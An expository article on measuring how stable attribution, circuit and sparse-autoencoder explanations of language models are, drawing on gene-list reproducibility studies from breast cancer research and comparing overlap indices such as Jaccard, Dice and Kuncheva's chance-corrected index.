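# Measuring the stability of attribution and feature-selection explanations for language models

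## What it means for an explanation to be stable

An explanation of a language model usually selects a few words in the prompt, or a few connections inside the network, that mattered for the output. The explanation is stable if this selection stays much the same when something that should make no difference changes, such as the random numbers at the start of training.

Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained two sentiment classifiers with the same data, architecture and settings. Only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the newly added layers, was different. Both classifiers gave a positive rating to a sentence from a film review, "an infectious cultural fable with a tasty balance of family drama and frenetic comedy". The three tokens (words or pieces of words) scored as most important for that rating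 were "fable", "infectious" and "cultural" for the first classifier, and "cultural", "balance" and "infectious" for the second. On this dataset, such pairs of classifiers gave the same answer for 93 to 96% of test sentences.

Whether one new token out of three is a large change depends on what the method was selecting, how it turned scores into a selection, and what else changed between the two runs.

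### Tokens, circuits and dictionaries

A token attribution gives every input token a score for its contribution to the output. Four ways of computing one come up again and again:

- Gradient methods, also called saliency, measure how fast the output changes as one nudges the vector that represents the token.
- Occlusion masks the token and records how far the output moves.
- LIME queries the model on many random variants of the input and fits a simple linear model to the answers, with more weight on variants close to the original.
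- SHAP drops many subsets of tokens and uses a rule from game theory to share out the prediction among them.

A circuit is a small set of connections inside the model that supposedly carries out a given task. Suppose the task is to make the verb agree with the subject. To score a connection, researchers run the model on "The book on the table" but replace that connection's signal with the one it would carry if the sentence began "The books". If the preference for a singular verb drops sharply, the connection gets a high score. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) describes averaging these scores over a dataset of such sentence pairs, then applying a rule that keeps some connections and discards the rest. Exact scores take two passes through the model for every connection and every example, so most researchers use faster approximations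 based on gradients.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The dictionary is itself a selection, since training could have settled on other features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their seed. With a dictionary of 131,000 features on the model Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only 30% of them. Entry 40 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to entry 40 in another, so counting shared features requires first deciding how similar two features must be to count as the same. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature's stability as the probability that a similar feature reappears in an independently trained SAE.

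### From scores to a selection matrix

Statisticians call anything a method can select a "feature", whether it is a gene, a token or a connection. Most methods start by scoring the features. Sorting the scores gives a ranking, and keeping the first k features gives a top-k set. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) note in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms* that a ranking cannot be recovered from a set, nor the scores from a ranking.

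Suppose four features score 0.90, 0.41, 0.40 and 0.05. Converting these scores to ranks 1 to 4 hides the large gap between the first two features and the near tie between the second and third. Reducing the ranking to a top-2 set also discards the order of its two members and any sign of how narrowly the third feature missed. If a new seed swaps the 0.41 and the 0.40, the scores barely change, but one of the two features in the set is replaced. When a method sorts by absolute value, as circuit methods commonly do, the ranking also omits whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

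The cutoff can also hide a change. Zafar and colleagues compared the top 25% of tokens, which is five for the film sentence. Both classifiers had the same top five, the four words already mentioned and "an", although their top-3 sets differed. For another sentence, about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", the two sets of six tokens shared only "at" and "yarn".

Repeat the whole procedure a few times and the results fit into a selection matrix, with one row per run, one column per feature, and a 1 wherever the run selected the feature. This one is invented:

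| | A | B | C | D | E | F | Set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Run 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Run 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Run 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Selection frequency | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | mean 3 |

Adding up a row gives the size of that run's set. A top-k rule would make all the sizes equal, but many methods have no fixed k, and a circuit can lose a few connections at the end when the method prunes those that lead nowhere. Averaging down a column gives the selection frequency, the share of runs that selected the feature. Comparing two rows gives their overlap. Runs 1 and 2 share two features, run 3 shares three with each of them, and run 4 shares only A with each of the others, so the overlaps for the six pairs add up to 11.

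The columns give the same total. If m runs select a feature, m(m − 1)/2 pairs of runs share it, so A counts six times, B three times, and C and D once each. The average overlap and the selection frequencies are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence about stability.

### What can vary, and what should follow

The usual definition goes back to a 2005 conference paper. The journal version, *Stability of feature selection algorithms* (Kalousis, Prados and Hilario, 2006), defines stability as the robustness of an algorithm's "feature preferences" to differences between training sets drawn from the same distribution. The data were largely on genes and proteins, where biologists would spend a lot of laboratory time on whatever the algorithm selected. Preferences can be scores, ranks or sets, and the choice affects the measured stability. For one selection method on colon tumour data,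 the average similarity between runs was 0.76 for the scores, 0.11 for the ranks and 0.49 for the top-ten sets.

That definition covers only changes in the data. Nogueira and colleagues add the algorithm's own randomness, and language models have other sources of change. Not every change counts against an explanation, so each source needs separate consideration.

Instability is easiest to judge when it comes from the explainer's own random sampling. LIME draws new random variants each time, so two calls on the same input can disagree. *S-LIME* (2021) reports running LIME 100 times on one prediction from breast cancer data, with five features selected per run. Only three features came up consistently. The model, the input and the question were the same throughout, so the differences came from LIME. Variation between SAEs trained with different seeds belongs here too, since the language model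 under study stays fixed. Several dictionaries may describe the same internal states equally well, and Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful decomposition rather than the list of features the model truly uses. But defending SAEs this way means giving up the stronger claim that they recover that list.

The next thing that can vary is the data sample, which for a circuit means the sentences over which the scores are averaged. A circuit for subject-verb agreement is presented as a claim about the task, not about a particular thousand sentences, so it should not change when a new sample is drawn from the same source. Even so, a selection can change without anyone having made a mistake. *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (He and Yu, 2010) lists among the causes of instability that several sets of features may be equally right, for instance because correlated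 genes can stand in for one another.

The model's training seed is a harder case. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 classifiers per dataset. Their seed controlled the order of the training examples, the neurons that training temporarily switches off, and the starting values of the final layer. They kept only models of statistically equal accuracy, explained only texts on which all of these models agreed, and used an explainer with no randomness of its own, so any remaining difference between explanations had to come from the models.

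The principle of implementation invariance requires identical explanations for functionally equivalent models, which *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) defines as models that make the same prediction for every possible input. Two classifiers that agree on 94% of a test set do not meet that standard, so the principle does not require their explanations to match. If a review contains several words of praise, one classifier may rely mostly on "infectious" and the other on "tasty", and two different explanations would then both be true. Zafar and colleagues suggest this kind of redundancy as a possible cause of their results.

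*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that a ranking of strongly correlated features cannot be both faithful to each model and stable across models, unless it reports a tie. This is because equally good models exist that rank two such features in opposite orders. A change of seed may therefore rightly change an explanation of one particular trained model, but it should not change a claim about what classifiers of this type rely on, or about what makes a review positive.

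Two phrasings of a prompt may look like the same task to a human reader while the model processes them differently. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that for subject-verb agreement in the small model GPT-2, the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. In that case the change in circuit is correct, and the mistake is to assume that the task has a single circuit.

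The last thing that can vary is the analyst's settings, such as the size of k, the method of corrupting the input, or the choice between mean and median when combining scores. Méloux and colleagues treat sensitivity to these settings separately from sampling variance. Some settings change the question being tested. For example, a larger k must give a larger set, and replacing "book" with "books" tests something different from what adding random noise tests. Other settings, such as the choice between two approximations to the same score, are matters of convenience, and a circuit that depends on them deserves suspicion.

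### Stability is not correctness

A method that always selected the first token, without using the model, would agree perfectly across runs. For any seed and any training sample, its selection matrix would have ones in the first column and zeros everywhere else. For the film sentence, it would return "an" every time.

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) points out that an explainer that gives the same explanation for every input is stable, however wrong that explanation is. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) scores reliability as 1/(1 + Δ), where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and its versions after small, harmless changes. A constant explanation has Δ = 0 and therefore gets the highest score, 1. The paper offers the index as a complement to tests of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects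 what the model does.

Real methods can behave much like the first-token method. Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained classifier with an untrained one that had the same pretrained language model but random final layers. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either set. For saliency, the average over 16 combinations of model and dataset was 68% between two trained classifiers and 69% between a trained and an untrained one. Much of saliency's stability therefore cannot have come from what the classifier learned about its task. SHAP did better on this test, with 65% between two trained classifiers and 29% between a trained and an untrained one.

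An explanation can also be correct and unstable. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree and two inputs that differ only in one feature, which is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The tree's first split falls between these values, so the inputs go down different branches. The tree probably uses quite different features in each branch, and a correct explainer has to report that difference.

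Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argue that whether an explanation should be stable depends on its purpose. Suppose an image classifier relies partly on background noise, and the noise differs between images. Someone debugging the classifier wants the explanation to show that noise, but someone trying to learn about the subject of the images needs an explanation at least as robust as the model, perhaps more so. That seems right, but it makes a stability score hard to interpret unless we know what the explanation is for.

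*Measuring the Stability of Feature Selection* compares stability to variance. A predictor can have very low variance around the wrong value. Similarly, disagreement between runs that differ only in the explainer's random sampling is a good reason to distrust any one of them, but runs that agree may all be wrong.

### Producing the runs and averaging over them

Researchers can test the effect of the random seed by retraining with a different one. New data are harder to get, so researchers usually simulate them from the data they have. The bootstrap does this by drawing n examples at random, with replacement, from a dataset of n. Some examples appear more than once, and about 37% do not appear at all. Méloux and colleagues made 100 such datasets and ran the full circuit-discovery procedure on each.

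Half-sampling draws n/2 examples without replacement. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2009) uses this size because it resembles the bootstrap most closely and takes less computation. A connection's score in a circuit is usually an average over examples, and for an average the two methods give about the same variance. If single examples have variance σ², a bootstrap average has variance of about σ²/n. An average over n/2 independent examples would have variance 2σ²/n, but drawing them without replacement from only n examples multiplies this by 1 − ½, giving σ²/n. Smaller subsamples measure the stability of explanations found from less data. Wu and colleagues drew 1,000 examples at a time from about 10,000, so they measured the stability of a circuit found from 1,000 examples. No form of resampling can show what would happen with a kind of sentence that is missing from the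 dataset.

The common practice is to compute a similarity for every pair of runs and take the mean. M runs give M(M − 1)/2 pairs, so the four subsamples of Wu and colleagues give 6 pairs and 100 bootstrap datasets give 4,950. Kalousis and colleagues had 45 pairs from ten training sets. They estimated that these sets overlapped by roughly 78%, so their runs should agree more than runs on fresh data would.

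In the invented matrix above, the Jaccard index is 0.5 between runs 1 and 2, and 0.75 between run 3 and either of them. Run 4 has an index of 0.25 with each of runs 1 and 2, and 0.2 with run 3. The mean of the six values is 0.45, which describes none of the pairs very well, because the first three runs agree with one another at 0.67 on average and run 4 agrees with them at 0.23. Each run also enters three of the six pairs, so one odd run lowers half the values, and a margin of error can't be calculated from their spread as if they were independent measurements.

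## What resampling showed about gene lists

Stability became a research subject largely because of studies on breast cancer. In the early 2000s, several groups looked for genes that would predict which patients were likely to relapse. They used microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes in a tumour at once. The genes they reported predicted outcomes fairly well, but each group reported different ones.

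In *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005) counted the genes that published lists had in common. The list of 456 genes from Sørlie and colleagues and the list of 231 from van 't Veer and colleagues shared 17. Sørlie's list shared only 2 genes with the list from a third group, Ramaswamy and colleagues.

### How small is an overlap of 17?

The two longer lists contain 456 + 231 − 17 = 670 different genes, so their Jaccard index is 17/670, or 0.025. Because the lists differ in length, the highest index they could have is 231/456, or 0.51, rather than 1. They would reach it if all 231 genes were also on the longer list.

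Two random lists would also share some genes. If both lists were drawn at random from the same pool of N genes, each of the 231 genes on one list would have a 456/N chance of being on the other, so the expected overlap would be 456 × 231/N. For a pool of 25,000 genes this is about 4, so the observed overlap of 17 is about four times what chance would produce. For a pool of 5,000 it is about 21, so the two lists agree slightly less than random ones would.

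These pool sizes are only illustrative. They are close to the 24,481 genes in van 't Veer's data and the roughly 5,000 left after the group filtered out genes whose activity hardly varied. But Sørlie's group used a different chip, and the lists don't show how many genes both groups could have selected. Ordinary data cleaning also changes the expected overlap of two random lists. In an example from *Overlapping Probabilities of Top Ranking Gene Lists, Hypergeometric Distribution*, removing 7,000 barely active genes left 15,283, which raises that overlap by nearly half.

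The groups were also asking somewhat different questions. Sørlie's group sorted tumours into subtypes by their overall pattern of gene activity, while van 't Veer's ranked genes by their correlation with patients' outcomes. Some of the disagreement may come from this, and some from the different chips and patients. The 17 genes alone are therefore weak evidence about how stable either method was.

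### One dataset, one method, many lists

To rule out these other explanations, Ein-Dor and colleagues used one dataset, van 't Veer's, and one method. The data covered 96 patients and, after filtering, 5,852 genes. For each gene, they calculated the correlation between its activity and the outcome, which was 1 if the patient had stayed free of metastases for more than five years and 0 otherwise. They then kept the 70 genes with the strongest correlations, positive or negative. Van 't Veer's group had built a 70-gene predictor in this way from 78 patients.

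In one experiment they repeatedly drew 77 of the 96 patients and selected the top 70 genes from each draw. Any two draws had at least 58 patients in common, yet their lists shared only 33.7 genes on average. With bootstrap samples of 77, the average fell to 12.2. Random lists of 70 from this pool would share 0.8 genes, so the selections did reflect something in the data, but most of the genes on any one list were replaceable. Lists from two groups of new patients would probably share fewer than 12.2 genes, since two bootstrap samples still have about 30 patients in common.

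In another experiment they kept the patients fixed and varied the genes. They ranked all genes on one training set of 77 patients, built a predictor from genes 1 to 70, another from genes 71 to 140, and so on down the ranking, and tested each on the remaining 19 patients. Seven of the lower groups predicted outcomes as well as the top 70, including the group ranked 701 to 770. They repeated this for 1,000 different splits of the patients. In more than 70% of the splits at least one lower-ranked group matched or beat the top 70, and on average about four did.

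A test on 19 patients is coarse, since each mistake changes the error rate by five percentage points. The 1,000 splits don't help much, because they reuse the same 96 women. "Equally predictive" here means that this dataset was too small to show a difference.

Ein-Dor and colleagues gave three reasons for the instability:

- Many genes correlate with survival. They counted 1,234, allowing for about 10% false positives.
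- The correlations differ little from one another.
- Each correlation changes a good deal with the choice of patients. With 77 patients its standard deviation was about 0.1, while the genes at the top had correlations between 0.3 and 0.5.

A gene can therefore fall from the top 70 to a rank in the hundreds without any change in its true relation to the disease. The second and third reasons explain why the lists change, and the first explains why the predictions remain almost as accurate.

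Venet, Dumont and Detours later made the first reason more concrete in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* (2011). They compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of genes, and 28 of the signatures were no more strongly associated with outcome than the random sets. A set of genes from a study of laughter after meals was also associated with outcome. They argue that the activity of a large share of all genes follows proliferation, the rate at which cells divide, and that proliferation carries most of the information about prognosis. Almost any handful of genes would therefore measure proliferation to some extent.

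### How many patients would a repeatable list need?

If noise in the correlations causes the problem, including more patients should fix it. Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list*, estimated that two breast cancer studies would need several thousand patients each for their lists to typically share 50% of their genes. Most studies at the time had between a few dozen and a few hundred patients.

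The same researchers generalized this reasoning in *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany, 2012). Every gene has a true correlation with outcome, the one we would find if we could measure all patients. In a study of n patients, the measured correlation is this value plus noise. After Fisher's transformation, a standard rescaling of the correlations, the noise has a variance of about 1/(n − 3) for every gene, which gives a standard deviation of 0.12 for 77 patients and 0.03 for 1,000. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the observed correlations gives an estimate of the variance of the true ones. From the noise variance and this estimate, one can calculate how much of the true top list a study of any size will recover.

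For six cancer datasets, with lists of 1% of the genes, Zuk and colleagues found that a study would need around 1,000 patients to recover about half of the true list. Two such studies would usually share less than half of their genes, because each misses some that the other finds, so agreement between two lists takes even more patients.

The calculation assumes that the genes' true correlations with the outcome, which nobody has measured perfectly, follow a bell curve. If they do, the genes just inside the true top list are hardly different from those just outside it. Jacobovic (2017), in *Are Thousands of Samples Really Needed to Generate Robust Gene-List*, simulated a case where they don't. Of 20,000 genes, 100 contributed equally to the outcome, each with a true correlation of 0.1, and the rest had a true correlation of zero. With 59 simulated patients, the observed correlations still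 looked like a bell curve, so the data passed the original method's check. Yet the method overestimated the number of patients needed, because a bell curve has no gap between the top genes and the rest. In the simulation that gap was 0.1, which is about three times the noise with 1,000 patients.

*Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* (Kim, 2009) also provides evidence from real patients. Kim pooled eight breast cancer datasets from the same type of chip, which gave 1,372 patients with known survival. For each sample size from 100 to 600, Kim drew 200 random samples, selected the 100 genes most strongly associated with survival in each, and compared every pair of lists. The average overlap was 1.33% with 100 patients and 16.56% with 600. Kim considered this a good match for the earlier estimate, which Kim reported as 500 to 800 patients for 20% overlap and 2,000 to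 3,000 for 50%.

The match is less close than it looks because Kim's samples came from one pool. Two random samples of 600 out of 1,372 have about 262 patients in common, or 44% of each sample, while two samples of 100 have about 7. Some of the rise in overlap between gene lists comes from reusing the same patients, and two separate studies of 600 would probably agree less. Jacobovic's simulation suggests that the 2006 estimate was too high, while Kim's data suggest that it may have been too low for breast cancer. Kim's data deserve more weight here because they come from real patients.

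Kim also measured how often predictors trained on different samples gave the same patient the same prognosis. With one simple type of classifier, they agreed on 83.3% of test patients when trained on 100 patients, 94.61% with 300 and 96.52% with 500. A few hundred patients were enough for consistent predictions, but far too few for consistent gene lists. However, the best average error rate Kim reached with any classifier was 34.66%, so the predictors mostly agreed with one another even about patients they got wrong.

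### Changing the selection method

Ranking genes one at a time is crude, so a better algorithm might give more stable lists without more patients. Haury, Gestraud and Vert (2011), in *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability*, tested this on four breast cancer datasets of 125 to 286 patients, with 12,065 genes. They compared eight selection methods, running each one once and also in three versions that combined the results from 50 bootstrap samples in different ways. Every method had to select 100 genes.

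Haury and colleagues measured stability as the share of genes common to two lists. The lists came from two samples that shared 80% of their patients, two halves of a dataset with no patients in common, or two different datasets. Overlapping samples made the methods look far more stable than they were. Separate halves gave about the same low stability as different datasets, even though different datasets come from different hospitals and laboratory procedures. They concluded that studies disagreed mainly because they had too few patients for so many genes. Comparing samples that don't overlap is therefore a better way to estimate how a selection would hold up on new data, although each sample is only half the size of the dataset.

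Their gene count also helps interpret Kim's result, because both datasets came from the same type of chip. Two random lists of 100 genes drawn from 12,065 would share 0.8 genes on average. If Kim's pool was about this size, the lists from 100 patients, which shared 1.33 genes, were barely better than random.

The more elaborate methods did not help much. Student's t-test, which compares a gene's average activity in the two groups of patients, gave the best combination of accuracy and stability. The Lasso, a regression method that tries to keep only one of several genes carrying the same information, was unstable, as expected when many genes are redundant. Combining results from bootstrap samples made some methods more stable but did not clearly improve the best ones.

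The methods also differed little in accuracy. Haury and colleagues scored each predictor by the probability that it ranks a patient who relapsed as higher risk than one who did not, so guessing scores 0.5. With the classifier they preferred, genes chosen by the t-test scored 0.66 and 100 genes chosen at random scored 0.62. In this comparison, no method was significantly better than random selection. The gap was wider for shorter lists, so careful selection may matter more for a list of ten genes than for a list of a hundred.

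### Choosing between the lists

Resampling can show that a gene list depends on which patients happened to be in the study, and comparing the resulting predictors can show that many genes are interchangeable for prediction. Neither result identifies the right list, and stability doesn't either. Two of the methods that Haury and colleagues tested, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, were more stable but less accurate than random selection. Both compare how a gene's activity is distributed in the two groups of patients. Their lists were so stable because they kept choosing genes with low activity and a few extreme values, almost regardless of who had relapsed.

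A doctor who only needs a prognosis can use any of several lists, so the lack of overlap does little harm. It matters more to a researcher looking for a drug target. Ein-Dor and colleagues pointed out that several genes with known roles in cancer ranked outside the top 70, such as EZH2 at 92 and NRAS at 260, and they advised such researchers to search the whole list of genes related to survival. A stability measure that gives credit for similar genes would make the disagreement look smaller, but it would not show which of those genes drives the disease.

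More patients might not settle this either. Ein-Dor and colleagues suggested that breast cancer may consist of subgroups, each with its own "master genes" that control whether the tumour spreads. Such a gene could correlate strongly with survival in its own subgroup and weakly elsewhere. In a large enough mixed sample, it would get the same middling rank every time. The gene list would then be stable but still leave out the gene that matters most to some of the patients.

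To find out whether a gene drives the disease, researchers have to change its activity in the laboratory and see what happens to the tumour. The corresponding test on a language model takes much less work, because researchers only have to run the model again with a token or a connection altered.

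## Overlap indices, set size and chance

Chance explained very little of the agreement between Ein-Dor's gene lists, because each held only 70 of 5,852 genes. Chance matters much more in a 20-token sentence, where two random sets of five tokens share 1.25 tokens on average, a quarter of each set. An index that ignores chance overlap makes selections from small pools look more stable than selections from large ones, even when both are random.

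### Four scores for one pair of sets

Suppose a method selects three features from a pool of ten. One run selects features 2, 7 and 9, and another selects 3, 7 and 9, so the runs share two features. Four common indices give this pair three different scores:

- The Jaccard index, shared features over all features in either set, is 2/4, or 0.5.
- The Dice index divides the shared features by the average size of the two sets, which gives 2/3, or 0.67.
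- The percentage of overlapping genes (POG) divides the shared features by the size of one of the sets. This also gives 0.67.
- Relative Hamming similarity is the share of the whole pool on which the runs agree, including features that neither selected. The runs disagree only about features 2 and 3, so the similarity is 8/10, or 0.8.

By early 2018, Nogueira and colleagues had found at least 15 stability measures in the literature. They repeated an earlier warning that researchers may end up using whichever measure makes their own algorithm look most stable.

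Dice and POG are equal only when the sets have the same size. Otherwise POG depends on which set's size is the denominator. *A network-based method to evaluate quality of reproducibility of differential expression* compares lists of 963 and 856 genes from two breast cancer datasets. POG is 0.32 when divided by the size of the longer list and 0.36 when divided by that of the shorter one. Dice gives a single value of about 0.34, and Jaccard gives about 0.20.

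If two sets each contain k features and share r of them, they contain 2k − r distinct features in total, so the Jaccard index is r/(2k − r). Dice and POG both equal r/k, the shared fraction. The Jaccard index rises nonlinearly with this fraction. It is 0.33 when the sets share half their features, 0.67 when they share 80%, and 0.82 when they share 90%.

The curve also affects averages. Suppose three runs of one method select the feature pairs AB, AB and CD, while three runs of another select AB, AC and BD. Both methods select A and B twice and C and D once, so their average overlap is the same, two thirds of a feature. But the mean Jaccard index is 0.33 for the first method and 0.22 for the second, because two runs that match fully have an index of 1, while two runs that share one of their two features have an index of only 1/3. A mean Jaccard index alone therefore doesn't determine the average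 shared fraction. Neither does a mean Jaccard distance (one minus the index), which *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses to compare repeated SHAP runs.

### What two random sets share

As with the breast cancer lists, the expected overlap of two random sets is the product of their sizes divided by the size of the pool. For two sets of k features from a pool of n, this is k²/n, so two random sets of three features from a pool of ten share 0.9 features on average.

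The hypergeometric distribution gives the probability of each possible overlap. To share exactly r features, the second set must take r of the k features in the first set and k − r of the n − k features outside it. With three features out of ten, there are 120 possible second sets:

- 35 share nothing with the first set.
- 63 share one feature.
- 21 share two.
- One shares all three.

The average overlap is (63 + 42 + 3)/120, which is again 0.9. In 22 of the 120 cases, or 18%, a random set would match the first set at least as well as the second run's set did in the example.

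Dividing the expected overlap by k gives the expected shared fraction, k/n. If each run selects a quarter of the pool at random, two runs will share a quarter of their features on average.

### Subtracting the chance overlap

Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, was studying a method that builds up a set one feature at a time, always adding the feature that most improves a classifier's estimated accuracy. The estimate depends on how one happens to split the data, and a different choice at an early step can change every later one. She wanted an index that rises with the overlap, has fixed limits, and takes a constant value for random sets. Her solution has the general form

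(observed overlap − expected overlap) / (maximum overlap − expected overlap).

The maximum overlap is k and the expected overlap is k²/n. Inserting these and multiplying the top and bottom by n gives

(r − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (rn − k²) / (k(n − k)).

The pair of sets used so far comes from her ten-feature example. With r = 2, k = 3 and n = 10, the index is (20 − 9)/(3 × 7) = 11/21, or 0.52. The two runs share 1.1 more features than expected by chance, and the maximum possible excess is 2.1.

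Identical sets score 1 and random sets score 0 on average. The minimum, −1, occurs only when each set contains half the pool and the two don't overlap. In a large pool, even sets with nothing in common score close to zero. For example, two such sets of five features out of 200 score −0.03. A slightly negative score is therefore not evidence that one run avoided the other's features. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) applies the same form of correction to attributions for DNA sequences, and treats scores of −0.042 and −0.041 as uninformative for this reason.

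To test the index, Kuncheva generated ten random orderings of ten features. For each k from 1 to 9, she took the first k features of every ordering and averaged each index over all 45 pairs. Her index stayed around zero throughout. The Jaccard index rose with k, while Hamming similarity was high for very small and very large sets and lower in between. Nogueira and colleagues repeated the test with 100 random sets and added Dice and POG, which also rise with k. The hypergeometric distribution gives the exact averages that such experiments approach:

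| Features selected out of 10 | Hamming | Jaccard | Dice and POG | Kuncheva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0 |

In Kuncheva's ten-feature example, the first nine features of the two runs have eight in common, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.8 but a value of −0.11 on Kuncheva's index. Any two sets of nine features chosen from ten share at least eight, so even random sets have a Jaccard index of at least 0.8, a value that would normally suggest a very stable method.

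Kuncheva also tried the index on real data, including a spam-recognition dataset that described 4,601 emails by 57 features, mostly the frequencies of particular words and characters. She ran the selection ten times with accuracy estimates averaged over 10 random splits of the data, and ten times with estimates averaged over 100 splits. The less noisy estimates gave more stable selections. With 100 splits, all ten runs selected the frequency of the dollar sign first. The runs also agreed well near the end of the orderings, where they left words such as "you" and "receive" until last. The Jaccard index would have been high there even by chance, but a high corrected index shows that the runs agreed on what to leave out.

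She then compared two ways of using ten different orderings of the same features. One combines them by adding up each feature's ranks, and the other keeps the single run with the lowest error during training. Over ten datasets, the combined ordering tended to do better when the index was at least 0.5, and the single run tended to do better below that. Eight of the ten datasets fitted this pattern at each number of splits. She called the experiment exploratory, and eight out of ten is not much evidence for a general threshold.

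### The same overlap in pools of different sizes

Suppose two runs select five features each and share three. The Jaccard index is 3/7, or 0.43, whatever the size of the pool. The other numbers change:

| Pool size n | Expected overlap | Jaccard | Hamming | Kuncheva | Probability that random sets share 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 in 2 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 1 in 14 |
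| 200 | 0.125 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 1 in 13,000 |

An overlap of three features is barely more than expected by chance in a pool of ten, but far more in a pool of 200. Hamming similarity approaches 1 in large pools because most features go unselected in both runs.

When k is tiny compared with n, Kuncheva's index approaches the shared fraction s = r/k, which is 0.60 here. Dividing the top and bottom of her formula by k gives (s − p)/(1 − p), where p = k/n is the fraction expected by chance. This expression approaches s as p approaches zero.

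For short gene lists, correcting for chance makes almost no difference. *Reproducibility of microarray data* (Chen, Hsueh and colleagues, 2007) compared lists of 100 genes from two makes of chip that had measured the same samples. The lists shared 14 genes when ranked by statistical significance and 64 when ranked by the size of the difference between samples. The pool had 12,091 genes, so the correction lowers 0.14 to 0.13 and leaves 0.64 unchanged to two decimals. The ranking method mattered far more than the choice between POG and Kuncheva's index.

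For the sentence about "a deftly wrought suspense yarn", Zafar and colleagues compared two sets of six tokens that shared two. Six tokens were a quarter of the sentence, so it had about 24 tokens. The shared fraction is 0.33, but Kuncheva's index, which corrects for chance overlap, is only 0.11.

The last column of the table gives the probability of such an overlap by chance. As the pool grows from 20 to 200, this probability falls about a thousandfold, while the index rises only from 0.47 to 0.59. The index measures agreement beyond chance by subtracting the average random overlap, but it ignores the spread of random overlaps, so it does not measure how confident one can be that the agreement is real.

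### What the correction assumes

Kuncheva's index requires both sets to have the same size, as He and Yu note in their list of measures. Methods that choose their own number of features can return sets of different sizes, so they need an index designed for unequal sizes.

The index also requires a definite n, which the analyst often has to choose. The chips in the study by Chen and colleagues carried between 32,878 and 54,675 probes, short pieces of DNA that each detect one gene, but only 12,091 genes were common to all the chips. For lists of 100 genes, the choice among these numbers barely changes the index. For two lists of 4,000 genes that shared half their members, the index would be 0.25 with a pool of 12,091 and 0.46 with a pool of 54,675.

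Anyone can therefore raise the index by adding features that no run would select. Take the pool of ten in the last table and add 190 useless features. Each run selects the same five features as before, and the runs still share three, but the index rises from 0.20 to 0.59. Counting the padding tokens that bring short text inputs up to a fixed length would have the same effect. A sensible n includes only features that the method could plausibly have selected, and a stability score means little without the n and k used to compute it.

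The expected overlap also depends on what counts as a match. *The balance of reproducibility, sensitivity, and specificity* (Shi, Jones and colleagues, 2008) counts a gene as shared only if its activity changed in the same direction in both experiments. If both lists include every gene and the directions are random, the expected POG is 50%, instead of the 100% it would be without the condition on direction. Under the stricter rule the expected overlap is k²/(2n), so Kuncheva's formula subtracts twice as much as it should. The same problem arises with attributions if a token counts as shared only when it raises the output in both runs or lowers it in both.

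The most troublesome assumption is that every feature is equally likely to be selected by chance. Suppose instead that each run selects feature f with probability p_f. Two independent runs both select it with probability p_f², so the expected overlap is the sum of these squares over all features. Because the probabilities add up to k, this sum is smallest when they are all equal, where it is k²/n. Unequal probabilities raise the expected overlap above k²/n, but Kuncheva's index always subtracts this minimum.

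For example, a method might ignore the data and pick three features at random, but always from the same five in a pool of ten. Two of its runs would share 9/5 = 1.8 features on average, and Kuncheva's index would average 0.43. The two stable but inaccurate methods in Haury and colleagues' comparison had a preference of this kind, which the index would count as stability.

Lowering the score of every method with uneven selection frequencies would also be wrong, because a method that reliably finds the relevant features has them too. The selections alone do not show whether a method favors features because they are relevant or for some other reason. One way to find out is to run the method on data where the features do not predict the outcome, for instance after shuffling the patients' outcomes, and use the overlap between those runs as the chance level. Text needs its own baseline for similar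 reasons.

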